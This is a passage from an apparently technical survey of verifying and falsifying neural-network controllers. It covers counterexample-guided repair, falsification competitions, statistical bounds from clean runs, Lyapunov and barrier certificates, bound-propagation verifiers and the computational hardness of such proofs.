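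The result about minimal counterexamples is consistent with the example of θ, where the loop ended only with the worst-case counterexample, because the two make different assumptions about the learner. Jha and Seshia ask whether any learner could succeed, while Boetius and colleagues consider one that always chooses the θ that minimizes the objective among those that fit the collection. A learner that adds a margin would finish with either kind of counterexample. Designers whose loop will not end can therefore change the repair step, which may well take less work than building a verifier that finds the worst case.

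For finite sets of programs, Jha and Seshia also give a lower limit on the number of counterexamples. It is the teaching dimension, the number of examples a perfect teacher would need to identify the hardest program in the set. If every candidate is a rule of the form "accept all whole numbers from t upwards", the teacher needs only two examples to identify the rule: t, which it accepts, and t − 1, which it rejects.

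The number of examples needed can also be huge. Suppose the candidates are "reject everything" and, for each k from 1 to a million, "reject everything except k". To teach "reject everything", the teacher must show all million numbers, because each one rules out only a single alternative. A component that might have one isolated fault somewhere is much more like this second set. Jha and Seshia also proved that the synthesis problem is NP-hard for a large class of these methods, even on finite domains, so we should not expect any of them to be fast in every case.

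### What happened in practice

Boetius and colleagues then ran the loop on several kinds of network, including a group from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network in this group takes five measurements of an encounter with another aircraft and scores five possible steering instructions. The instruction to carry on must not get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and slow, but 34 of the networks violated this rule.

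Another network recognised handwritten digits. In each of 50 tasks, its answers for 25 chosen images had to stay the same when every pixel changed by up to 0.03. The remaining tasks concerned a database index and a simulation of colliding particles. The team gave each repair of an aircraft or digit network three hours, and every other repair one hour.

| Networks | Tasks | Repaired with worst-case counterexamples | Repaired with any counterexample |
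|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 34 | 82% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | 50 | 96% | 100% |
| Database index | 50 | 92% | 92% |
| Colliding particles | 100 | 90% | 90% |

So the early-exit verifier did at least as well as the optimal one, despite the theory. Worst-case counterexamples often led to fewer rounds, but each took longer to find, and for the larger networks the loop usually took longer overall. Where repair failed, either the time ran out or the repair step could not remove a counterexample. The team saw no case in which the rounds continued indefinitely. The repairs did little harm to the networks' ordinary performance, and the digit network's accuracy stayed at about 97%.

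Nobody has fully explained why the loop behaves so well. The experiments used a margin of 0.0001 in the repair step, but such a small margin can hardly be the whole reason.

The team also tried a falsifier called BIM, which starts from random inputs and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that lowers g. They ran the loop with BIM until it found nothing more, then switched to the verifier. On the digit network, this combination was the fastest method in 70% of the tasks, and the verifier alone was fastest in 26%. BIM was about ten times as fast as the verifier and sometimes found worse violations.

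But the verifier often found more counterexamples after BIM had stopped finding any, and the network then needed several more repairs. On the aircraft networks, BIM generally found no counterexamples, although all 34 networks violated their specifications. If the team had used only BIM, the loop would usually have stopped in the first round and left these networks unrepaired.

### When a falsifier finds nothing

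A falsifier may find no counterexample because none exists, because it ran out of time, or because it searched in the wrong places, and the result looks the same in each case. Waga (2020) complained in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* that a failed search leaves engineers with "very small information".

When his own tool, FalCAuN, finds no violation, it still leaves engineers with a simplified, finite-state model of the system that they can use to check other requirements. FalCAuN builds this model as it runs the simulator, and a model checker then examines it. If the model violates the specification on some input, FalCAuN tries that input on the real system. If the model passes, FalCAuN looks for differences between the model and the system and improves the model. But when FalCAuN reports that the system is correct, it may be wrong, because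 the model may still differ from the system. Proving the system correct this way requires an extra assumption, such as a known limit on the number of states in the system.

The annual ARCH-COMP competition shows how much the results depend on the choice of falsifier. Each tool makes ten attempts to violate each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, in which eight tools took part. It names no winner because every tool had strengths and weaknesses.

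The table compares four methods on six of the requirements, giving the number of successful attempts out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those attempts. ForeSee, which took part in 2026, breaks a complicated formula into parts so that a signal with large values, such as engine speed, does not mask the others. FReaK did not take part in 2026, so its results come from the 2025 edition. It fits a simplified model to the runs so far, calculates which input would do worst in that model, and tries that input in the simulator. The last column comes from the September 2026 study by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, who used a language model as the falsifier and allowed it only 100 simulations per attempt.

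| Requirement | Random sampling | ForeSee | FReaK | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car's speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 8 (473) | 10 (5) | 10 (1) |
| After a change into first gear, the gearbox stays there for 2.5 seconds | 1 (923) | 10 (34) | 10 (9) | 0 |
| In a line of five cars, the gap between the last two reaches 15 at least once in every 30 seconds | 10 (15) | 0 | 10 (3) | 10 (1) |
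| At least once in every 30 seconds, that gap begins a 5-second spell at 8 or more | 0 | 8 (523) | 10 (177) | 5 (59) |
| A levitating magnet settles near its target position | 10 (39) | 10 (73) | 10 (2) | 1 (97) |
| The pressure in a steam condenser stays between 87 and 87.5 | 0 | 0 | 10 (45) | 0 |

All six requirements are false, since FReaK found a violation of each in every attempt. ForeSee easily beat random sampling on some of them, but found no violation of the third, which random sampling falsified after about 15 simulations.

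The steam condenser is the most worrying case. FReaK found a failure in all ten attempts in 2025, but no tool that reported a result for the condenser in the 2026 competition found one. An engineer who read only the 2026 results might well have concluded that the condenser was safe.

### Language models as falsifiers

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Its advantage over the established tools came largely from information about what the signals meant. In a separate test, an even smaller model received only numbered inputs and a robustness value after each run. It needed 25 simulations on average to break the speed limit, and failed in one attempt out of ten. When the researchers gave it the requirement and the names "throttle", "brake" and "speed", it needed 1.4 simulations and always succeeded.

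Common sense helped less with the gearbox. A gear is a whole number, so the robustness value stays the same over large regions and doesn't indicate which direction to search. GPT-5-mini failed in every attempt to falsify four requirements, including two about gears and the one about the condenser. A larger budget might have changed some of these results. More capable models generally did better in the study, so newer ones would probably do better.

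The method needs fewer simulations but doesn't necessarily save time or money. On the car benchmark, GPT-5-mini took about 82 seconds per attempt at a new input, so the method makes sense when a single simulation takes many minutes, but much less so when it takes a fraction of a second.

The 2026 competition also included GLLMPro, a tool that used a language model, the full GPT-5. In all ten attempts, its first simulation broke the speed limit. Random sampling and two of the established tools never broke it. Language models therefore make obvious failures harder to miss.

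### How much do clean runs show?

Random sampling is often a poor way to find failures, but its advantage over more sophisticated methods is that if it finds none, we can calculate what that shows.

Suppose that we draw the conditions for each run independently from a fixed distribution, and that a run fails with probability p. The probability that n runs in a row are clean is

(1 − p)^n

If this is below 5%, a clean record would be a surprising result, so we can rule out that value of p with 95% confidence. The borderline value satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

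p ≈ 3/n

After 4,000 clean runs, we can say that the failure rate is below about 0.075%. To show that it is below one in a billion, we would need about three billion clean runs. Waga notes that simulators for self-driving cars run at roughly the speed of real life. At 30 seconds per run, three billion runs would take one simulator more than 2,800 years, or 10,000 simulators more than three months.

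A network with a low failure rate can still be incorrect. In the vehicle-tracking study by Clavière and colleagues, a falsifier found failures in networks that had passed 250 random starts. This is possible because 250 clean runs only bound the failure rate at about 1.2%.

The bound also holds only for the distribution the inputs were sampled from. In ARCH-COMP, ten random-sampling attempts of 1,500 simulations each found no violation of the speed limit. These 15,000 runs put the failure rate below 0.02%, which is probably true for random pedal movements. But the car breaks the limit if the driver holds the throttle down. Random inputs almost never do this for 20 seconds, though real drivers might.

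The formula no longer applies when a falsifier chooses the runs, because it picks each new input based on earlier results, so the runs are not independent. It may run a million simulations around one low point and never test the region where the failures are.

One tool in the competition, Part-X, is designed to get a statistical bound from a search anyway. It divides the input space into regions, fits a statistical model of the robustness value in each, and estimates the share of the space that violates the requirement. For the fourth requirement in the table, it found no violations and reported a 95% upper bound of zero on that share. But ForeSee found a violation of the same requirement in eight of ten attempts.

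That could just mean that the failures occupy a very small region, but this explanation fits another Part-X result less well. With a fixed input format, Part-X again gave an upper bound of zero for a requirement about second gear, even though it had found failures in all ten attempts. Random sampling violated that requirement after 74 simulations on average, which suggests a failure rate of more than 1%. Khandait and colleagues publish these bounds without analysing them in depth, and the bounds should not count as evidence of safety.

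### Training on the test

The formula fails even more badly when the runs have already been used for training. If engineers retrain a network until it passes a set of runs, it will pass them whatever its true failure rate is.

In the example with one weight, θ passes on a million collected inputs after a million rounds with the creeping counterexamples. The formula would put its failure rate below three in a million, but its true failure rate on inputs drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 is just over 50%.

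A network can also overfit to its falsifier, which then stops finding failures although many remain. If the falsifier always searches the same part of the input space, training will remove the failures there and may leave all the others. If it follows the slope of g, as BIM does, training may leave failures where g is flat. In both cases the search takes longer and longer, which looks like progress to the engineers. The search slowed in the same way for Dreossi and colleagues' car detector, although its failures became no milder.

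A different falsifier might reveal some of this, so it is sensible to change tools between rounds. However, changing tools does not quantify the remaining failures.

To get a valid bound on the failure rate without a verifier, engineers have to finish training, freeze the network, and then draw new runs at random. If none of these runs fails, the 3/n formula applies. If one fails and they retrain on it, they need a new set of runs to test the next version.

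Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a faulty version passes by luck. If engineers test ten faulty versions, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 40%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, they can allow each version only a 0.5% chance. The natural logarithm of 0.005 is about −5.3, so the bound becomes 5.3/n. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion then takes about 5.3 billion new runs for every version they test.

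## Where has such a loop ended in a proof?

The loop has ended in a proof for small control systems with known equations of motion, such as a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. In each case, the learned component is a small neural network that computes a force from a few numbers, such as angles and speeds, rather than from camera images.

These proofs rely on a certificate, a second function that researchers usually train along with the controller. If the certificate has certain properties, the system is stable or safe for all time. A verifier can check those properties over a single step of the system's motion, without analyzing whole runs.

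### A function that falls at every step

The best-known certificate is the Lyapunov function. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, compares it to stored energy that is lowest at the target and decreases along every run. Computer scientists prove that a program halts in a similar way, by finding a positive quantity that gets smaller at each step until the program ends.

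Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, give an example simple enough to work out by hand. A point x = (x₁, x₂) should move to the origin. At each step the controller chooses a push u, and the point moves to x + 0.1u. If the controller always chooses u = −x, the new position is 0.9x. Let V be the squared distance from the origin:

V(x) = x₁² + x₂²

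Multiplying x by 0.9 multiplies V by 0.81, so

V(next) = 0.81 V(x)

V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls by 19% at every step. For a point that starts at (1, 1), V is 2, then 1.62, then about 1.31. After 50 steps V is about 0.00005, and the point is within 0.01 of the target.

We could have known how that run would end without calculating it, because if every step reduces V by at least a fixed share, whatever the state, every run must settle at the target. So to prove a claim about infinitely long runs, we can prove an inequality about a single step for every state in some region.

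Real controllers also have limits. A weak motor can't bring a pendulum upright from every starting position, so the proof has to say where it applies. The set of starting states from which the system settles is called the region of attraction. To certify part of it, researchers choose a box B around the target and a level ρ, and check this condition for every x in B:

V(x) ≥ ρ, or else V(next) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and the next state is also in B

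Here κ is the fraction by which V must fall, for instance 0.1. If a run starts in the box with V below ρ, V stays below ρ and the run stays in the box, where the proof applies. The guarantee does not cover states with V at or above ρ.

Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box, then certified only the largest set of the form V < c that fitted inside it. In the example, where the box is a square from −1 to 1 in each direction, that set is a circle covering about 79% of the square, while the condition above certifies the whole square. The difference mattered more for a drone with six state variables. When Yang's team required V to fall everywhere in the box, their search kept finding violations and they could not verify the controller.

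### Barrier functions and disturbances

A Lyapunov function proves that a system reaches its target. For a requirement such as "never hit the wall", engineers use a barrier function h, which is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. In Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on using a leading verifier for control problems, the condition for continuous motion is

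rate of change of h ≥ −αh

for some positive number α, at every state where h is not negative. Well inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge, where h is zero, it may not fall at all. A system that starts in the safe set therefore stays there.

Satisfying the barrier condition does not guarantee reaching a target. A controller that keeps our point still also keeps h constant, so it satisfies the condition, but the point never reaches the origin. In the temporal logic introduced earlier, a barrier function proves an "always" property and a Lyapunov function proves an "eventually" property.

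The proof must allow for disturbances such as wind. Suppose V falls by 10% at each step, but a gust can add up to 0.05. When V is 0.5, the fall exactly cancels the worst gust. The tutorial's general rule is that if a disturbance can add at most v per step, and v/κ is no larger than ρ, a run that starts below the level ρ stays below it. The run may never settle at the target, because gusts can keep pushing it away. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* covers bounded disturbances in safety proofs.

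### Training the controller and the certificate together

Engineers traditionally found Lyapunov functions by hand, often from the physics of the system. Yang and colleagues instead trained the controller and the Lyapunov function V together.

The formulas for V and the controller satisfy some of the conditions whatever the weights are. For the larger systems, V is a quadratic function that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. The controller subtracts the network's output at the target from its output at the current state, so the system stays at the target once it gets there. Training then has to make V fall, keep the system inside the box, and make the certified region large.

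Suppose the network in our example wrongly pushes the point x = (0.5, 0) outwards with u = (1, 0). The point moves to (0.6, 0), and V rises from 0.25 to 0.36. With κ = 0.1, V should have fallen to 0.225 or less, so the violation is 0.135. Training changes the weights to reduce the violation. It can change either the push or V, since V only has to be some function that falls.

In each round, a falsifier starts from many random states and moves each one in the direction that increases the violation. The violations it finds go into the training data. Earlier teams had often used a verifier to produce the counterexamples, which is much slower. Yang's team found that the falsifier was enough to guide training, and ran the verifier only afterwards.

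If the verifier can't prove the condition, the team can lower ρ and try again on a smaller region. Repeating this finds roughly the largest region the verifier can handle. Being able to shrink the region makes a proof easier to reach than when the specification is fixed. But the certified region may be too small to be useful, so we need to know its size as well as whether a proof exists.

The verifier took 33 seconds for a pendulum and 1.1 hours for the drone with six state variables. It took 8.9 hours for a drone that estimated its state from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with light. These were the first formal stability proofs for neural controllers that receive only sensor readings, not the true state.

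### How the verifier computes its bounds

Yang's team used α,β-CROWN, the verifier that the tutorial describes. It relies on bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on a network's output for a whole region of inputs at once. A very small network is enough to show how this works. It has one input x between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

a = ReLU(2x − 1)

b = ReLU(x)

F(x) = a − b + 0.75

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. We want to prove that F is always positive. Its lowest value is 0.25, at x = 0.5, but the verifier has not yet established this.

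The simplest method tracks only the range of each quantity. Since 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, a lies between 0 and 1, and so does b. F is therefore at least 0 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. This bound is valid but doesn't prove what we want. It combines the lowest a with the highest b, which can't occur together because a is 0 only when x is at most 0.5, and b is 1 only when x is 1.

α,β-CROWN keeps track of this connection by using straight lines instead of ranges. For any slope s between 0 and 1, the line s(2x − 1) never lies above a. And b is simply x, because x is never negative here. So

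F(x) ≥ s(2x − 1) − x + 0.75

With s = 0, the right-hand side is 0.75 − x, which falls to −0.25 at x = 1. With s = 1, it is x − 0.25, which is −0.25 at x = 0. But with s = 0.5, the x terms cancel, leaving 0.25 for every x, which completes the proof. The α in the verifier's name refers to adjustable slopes like s, which the program can tune to improve the bound.

The terms rarely cancel so neatly in a larger network. If the bound is still too low, the verifier can use branch-and-bound, which cuts the region into smaller pieces and bounds each one separately. Suppose we had kept s = 0 and cut the interval at 0.5. On the left half, 2x − 1 is never positive, so a is exactly 0 and F = 0.75 − x, which is at least 0.25. On the right half, a is exactly 2x − 1 and F = x − 0.25, which is also at least 0.25. F is therefore positive on the whole interval.

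α,β-CROWN normally runs a falsifier before it attempts a proof, since a single counterexample would make the proof impossible. If the falsifier finds none, the program computes bounds for the whole region and then starts splitting it into pieces. It can process tens of thousands of pieces at a time on a graphics processor. The result is a proof, a counterexample, or "unknown" if time runs out.

To verify a controller, the program treats the controller, the equations of motion and V as one function and bounds the quantity that must not be negative. The number of pieces can grow very quickly with the number of state variables. Halving every side of a box gives 4 pieces with two variables and 256 with eight. Halving every side of those pieces gives 16 and 65,536.

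The proof is especially difficult near the target because V and its change from one step to the next both shrink to zero there, so even a slightly loose bound fails. Some methods leave out a small set around the target and prove only that every run enters that set and stays in it. This is good enough for most machines, but it is a weaker guarantee than settling exactly at the target.

### Training on the verifier's own bounds

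The small network also shows why a correct network can be hard to verify. No input makes F negative, so a falsifier will never find a counterexample to train on. But a verifier that tracks only ranges still computes a lower bound of −0.25 for F, so it can't finish the proof without splitting the interval.

Certified training corrects this by training on the bound. If we reduce the weight on b from 1 to 0.7, the lowest value that the ranges allow becomes 0 − 0.7 + 0.75 = 0.05, so the simple method now proves straight away that F is positive. Bound propagation uses ordinary arithmetic on the weights, so a training program can calculate how each weight affects the bound and adjust all the weights together.

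An earlier paper, *Design-while-verify* (2021), also used a verifier's results to steer training. The verifier computed the current controller's reachable sets, which contain every state that the system could be in after a given time. The method measured how well these sets avoided the unsafe states and reached the goal, then adjusted the controller's parameters to improve both. The final controller had a proof that it would reach the goal safely.

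*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied certified training to Lyapunov functions. The training examples are small boxes of states that together cover the whole region. After each pass through the data, the program halves any box where it can't yet prove the Lyapunov condition, choosing the cut that helps most. For a drone with six state variables, training started with about 46,000 boxes and ended with 29 million.

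By then the program could prove the condition on 95.6% of these boxes without splitting them further. α,β-CROWN completed the proof on the remaining 4.4%. Training also included a falsifier to remove obvious violations quickly.

Verification took 49 seconds, compared with 1.1 hours for Yang's controller, and the certified region was about 16 times as large. Part of the speedup came from giving the verifier the boxes left over from training, since verification took 144 seconds without them. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues put the advantage of certified training on this kind of drone at a factor of five, considerably less than these measurements suggest.

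Certified training moves much of the computation from the verifier to the training program. For the six-variable drone, training took 1.5 hours, compared with about 8 minutes for the method based on counterexamples. The total time for training and verification rose slightly, from 1.24 hours to 1.51. But for the harder drone with lidar, the total fell from 9 hours to 2.8.

### Why counterexamples alone are often not enough

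According to the tutorial, loops that train only on counterexamples have two weaknesses. They usually need a specially prepared starting point, and the networks they produce may be hard to verify. Shi's results illustrate the second weakness. The best evidence for the first comes from *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), an earlier study by Li, Zhong and colleagues, who also wrote the tutorial.

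They studied systems in continuous time and trained their controllers in two stages. The first stage finds a controller that mostly works, along with a rough estimate of its region of attraction. It uses a theorem by Vladimir Zubov about a kind of Lyapunov function that marks the region's exact edge. One such function adds up the system's distance from the target over a whole run and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. A run that never settles has an infinite total, which becomes 1, so states with values below 1 are inside the region.

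This helps with choosing training data. For the cart and pole, the region the team eventually found filled less than 1% of the box they trained on, so random sampling would mostly have picked states outside it. Instead, they mixed states from inside their current estimate of the region with states beyond its edge. They also enlarged the box during training to include the states that successful runs passed through.

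The second stage is the usual loop of finding violations and training on them. The team tested what happened when they left out parts of the method, using the cart and pole and the six-variable drone:

| Training method | Sampled runs all settle | Falsifier finds no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample loop only | 0% | 0% |
| First stage only | 100% | 0% |
| Both stages, but with random sampling | 0% | 0% |
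| Both stages | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are shares of repeated training attempts and were the same for both systems. The counterexample loop never succeeded by itself, because without a good starting point violations accumulated faster than training could remove them. The first stage alone produced controllers that seemed to work in every sampled run, but none of their certificates passed the falsifier. For the cart and pole, the full method also led to a formal proof in every attempt.

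### How large are the certified systems?

The table lists the main results. A state variable is one number needed to describe the system at a given moment, such as an angle or a speed. The first five rows cover models that advance in steps of 0.01 or 0.05 seconds, and the last three cover continuous motion.

| System | State variables | Study | Verification time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a strong motor | 2 | Shi and colleagues | 1.8 seconds | Settles at the target |
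| Cart and pole | 4 | Shi and colleagues | 2.7 seconds | Settles at the target |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | Shi and colleagues | 49 seconds | Settles at the target |
| Drone with lidar | 8 | Yang and colleagues | 8.9 hours | Settles at the target |
| Drone with lidar | 8 | Shi and colleagues | 0.8 hours | Settles at the target, from a region 164 times as large |
| Cart and pole | 4 | Li and colleagues | 21 hours | Enters a small set around the target and stays there |
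| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | Li and colleagues | 58 hours | Never leaves a certain set |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | Li and colleagues | No proof | More than a million sampled runs all settled |

The largest system with a full proof is the drone with lidar, which has eight variables. Only four are physical: the drone's height, its tilt, and the rate at which each is changing. The other four are the errors in the drone's estimates of those quantities. The controller and the network that estimates the state each have a single hidden layer of eight neurons and roughly a hundred adjustable parameters, far fewer than the image classifiers in the braking example.

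Even for such small networks, the verifier examined about 2.7 billion pieces of the region. When it started without the boxes from training, it hadn't finished after 12 hours.

The certified region is small as well. Based on Shi and colleagues' figures, it fills about 1% of the box for the six-variable drone and about 0.1% for the drone with lidar. The lidar drone's box extends only 10 centimetres from the desired height and covers tilts up to 36 degrees. The proof also assumes that nothing disturbs the drone after it starts, so it doesn't cover wind.

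Models that advance in steps are easier to verify, but their proofs don't directly cover what a real drone does between steps. For continuous motion, the verifier must bound how fast V changes, which means multiplying the slope of V by the speed of the system. Straight lines approximate products poorly, so the bounds are looser and the verifier has to split the region into more pieces.

This explains why the cart and pole took 2.7 seconds in one study and 21 hours in the other, although the two regions also differed greatly in size. Even so, α,β-CROWN was much faster than dReal, a general-purpose solver used in many earlier studies. On six systems with two variables, α,β-CROWN took at most about 4 seconds, while dReal took between 2 minutes and 11 hours. On the cart and pole, dReal returned no answer.

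Li and colleagues could prove only a weaker result for the six-variable drone in continuous time. They checked that V decreases throughout a thin shell where its value is between 0.2 and 0.20001. The drone can't leave the set inside the shell without crossing it, so a drone that starts in the set stays there. They didn't prove that the drone ever settles.

For the drone with twelve variables, a longer search often still found states where V failed to fall, and without a valid V there is no proof. The controller may still work well, and V may be the wrong function for it. The million clean runs suggest that failures are rare (below about three in a million, by the 3/n formula, if the team drew the starting states independently).

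These proofs also depend on software, and researchers have found mistakes in earlier work. Yang's team found that the verification program in a 2023 study skipped parts of the region for an aircraft with six variables. After they corrected the program, the original training method no longer worked for that aircraft. Li's team found that in two other studies the controller could fail to hold the system still at the target, so the claimed guarantees were invalid. Checking these proofs with an independent program would be worthwhile before anyone relies on them in a real aircraft.

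### When the equations are not fully known

All the systems in the table have known equations. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, relax this requirement slightly by assuming that engineers know which terms may appear in the equations, but not the numbers in front of them. For a pendulum, the terms might be its speed, the sine of its angle, and the motor's torque.

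If the measurements are exact and varied enough, solving a set of linear equations gives the missing numbers. The loop can then train a controller and a Lyapunov function as before. Three different falsifiers search for violations, and if they find none, dReal tries to prove the conditions everywhere except in a small ball around the target. If dReal fails, it returns a small region that may contain a violation, and training continues on states sampled from that region. When the measurements contain errors, the method requires the conditions to hold for every model that fits the data.

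Inside the ball, Hu and colleagues use a separate argument. They approximate the motion by a linear system, prove that this system settles, and show that the approximation error is too small to prevent the true motion from settling. This last step needs an upper limit on how sharply the true motion can curve, which they estimate by sampling many points in the ball and taking the largest value.

A sampled maximum may be lower than the true one, so this step is not strictly a proof. This is probably easy to fix, because bound propagation could give a guaranteed limit for such a small region.

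Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, replaced the equations with a neural network that predicts the next state. They studied lines of vehicles, drone formations and small power grids, where a disturbance can grow dangerously as it spreads. In traffic, for example, one driver brakes lightly, the next brakes harder, and cars further back have to stop.

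Their certificate gives each vehicle its own function Vᵢ. At every step, the new Vᵢ can be at most a weighted sum of the old values for that vehicle and its neighbours, plus a term for outside disturbances. The weights must add up to less than 1. For example, a car might have a weight of 0.6 on its own value and 0.3 on that of the car ahead. If no car's value is above 10, none can be above 9 at the next step, apart from the effect of new disturbances. The same limit holds for any number of cars, and a verifier can check the condition for each car separately.

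Since the network only approximates the real motion, Zhou and colleagues add a safety margin. They compare its predictions with the true next state at every point of a grid, and allow for the error to be larger between the points. Suppose the largest error on the grid is 0.01, the grid spacing is also 0.01, and the rates at which the true motion and the prediction can change add up to 4. The error anywhere is then at most

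0.01 + ½ × 4 × 0.01 = 0.03

The conditions on V must hold by a margin large enough to cover an error of this size. If they do, the guarantee applies to the real system as well as to the network that imitates it.

This argument requires a limit on how fast the real motion can change, which the team assumes engineers know from physics. It also requires a measurement at every grid point. Five quantities with 100 values each would take ten billion measurements, so a strict guarantee of this kind is realistic only when each vehicle's motion depends on very few quantities or a coarse grid is good enough.

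## Why are proofs about learned components so costly, and what makes them cheaper?

The drone with lidar had only eight state variables and very small networks, yet its proof had billions of pieces. Theorems about how hard such proofs can be in the worst case explain some of this difficulty. But an engineer can avoid much of it by choosing a component that is easy to verify.

### What the hardness results rule out

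A ReLU neuron is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. Once we fix which neurons are on, the whole network is a linear function, and linear programming can check it quickly. But there can be too many on-off patterns to check one by one. Each ACAS Xu aircraft network has 300 neurons, which allows up to 2^300 patterns, or about 10^90.

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved that checking ReLU networks is NP-complete. A fast method that worked for every such network would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

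We can see the connection by turning a logic puzzle into a network. Suppose the puzzle has a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". The network's inputs are A, B and C, each between 0 and 1. For every input it has a "rounding" output, and for every condition a "condition" output:

rounding output for A = A − ReLU(2A − 1)

condition output = 1 − ReLU(C − A − B)

A rounding output is 0 only when its input is exactly 0 or 1. For such inputs, each condition output is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it fails. Suppose the specification forbids any input that makes all the rounding outputs 0 and all the condition outputs 1. Any counterexample is then a solution to the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network would solve every such puzzle quickly.

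The theorem doesn't mean that every network is hard to verify. Reluplex handled networks about ten times as large as earlier tools could, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that in many cases it doesn't have to try both settings of a neuron.

Verification is harder for hybrid systems, which mix switching with continuous motion. Thomas Henzinger and colleagues showed in 1995 that whether such systems ever reach a given state is undecidable. Their continuous variables can encode a computer's memory, so a method that always answered this question could also decide whether any program halts. A verifier for these systems must therefore sometimes answer "unknown" or run forever, but it can still prove a particular system safe, for instance with a barrier function.

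Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals*, avoided part of this problem by allowing a small numerical error δ. Suppose we ask whether a car can ever touch an obstacle, with δ set to one millimetre. Their method either proves that it can't or reports that the gap can shrink to a millimetre or less. The proof is exact, but the report may be a false alarm, because the smallest gap could be half a millimetre.

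With this tolerance, an algorithm can always reach one of the two answers if every variable has a limited range, even when the formulas contain sines and exponentials. The solver dReal works this way. A designer can avoid the false alarms by building in a margin larger than δ, but the problem is still NP-hard.

Numerical error also causes trouble in practice. Early editions of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural-network verifiers, accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a tiny amount. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that one tool could then prove a property while another returned a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. If its output misses by up to 0.0001, the counterexample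 still earns points but no longer counts against a tool that has proved the property.

### Every extra dimension multiplies the work

A verifier that divides each axis of the input space into ten slices has to check 100 boxes in two dimensions and a trillion in twelve. The table shows how long this would take at a million boxes per second.

| Dimensions | Ten slices per axis | Twenty slices per axis |
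|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001 seconds | 0.0004 seconds |
| 6 | 1 second | 64 seconds |
| 12 | 12 days | 130 years |

So a faster computer helps less than we might expect. In twelve dimensions, a computer 4,096 times faster can only halve the width of the slices in the same time.

Good verifiers do better than this by cutting only where their bounds are too loose. Li and colleagues say a main reason general-purpose solvers scale poorly is that they make limited use of graphics processors.

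For an image with thousands of pixels, splitting the input space creates too many boxes to check, so verifiers usually split on neurons instead. They analyze the cases where a neuron is on and off separately, which tightens the bounds in each case. The number of cases no longer grows with the input dimensions, but it can double with every neuron split. NeuralSAT, one of the tools in the competition, reduces the number of cases with a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of on/off settings turns out to be impossible, it records the reason and skips other combinations that would fail for the same reason.

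### How a safe controller gets the answer "unknown"

A proof about a whole run is also difficult because errors build up from step to step. The verifier has to compute a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then use that set to compute the next, and so on, and each set is slightly too large.

Suppose a point rotates 45 degrees around the origin at each step. We know only that it starts somewhere in an upright square with sides of 0.1, and the verifier can store only upright boxes. After one step, the point's possible positions form a tilted square, and the smallest upright box around it has sides of about 0.14. The verifier then rotates this whole box, including the corners that the point can't reach, and draws another upright box around the result. The sides grow by a factor of √2 each time. After eight steps, the point is back in its original square, but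 the verifier's box has sides of 1.6.

This is called the wrapping effect. If the large box overlaps an obstacle, the verifier can't determine whether the system could hit it. Real tools use more flexible shapes than upright boxes, which slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

In *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis*, Wang and Zhu (2023) describe an oscillator with only two state variables that a controller must steer past an obstacle and into a small target region within 120 steps. The controller succeeded in extensive simulations, but the verifier's sets of possible states kept expanding until it could no longer confirm that the oscillator would always reach the target. For a simple neural controller on the same task, two leading verifiers of the time each took more than 100 seconds.

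An "unknown" result from a verifier is a particular problem for a counterexample-guided loop, because the loop may have no real failure to train on. Lyapunov and barrier functions avoid the build-up of errors, but someone has to find a suitable function.

### What current verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP 2026 set 3,618 problems on 553 networks, and thirteen tools took part. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for running out of time, but lost 150 points for a wrong answer. Time limits averaged about two and a half minutes per problem. The table shows some of the networks.

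| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov test for a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 27 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Image classifier for 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds |
| Networks with a special lattice structure | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 minutes |
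| VGG-16, a well-known image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 20 minutes |

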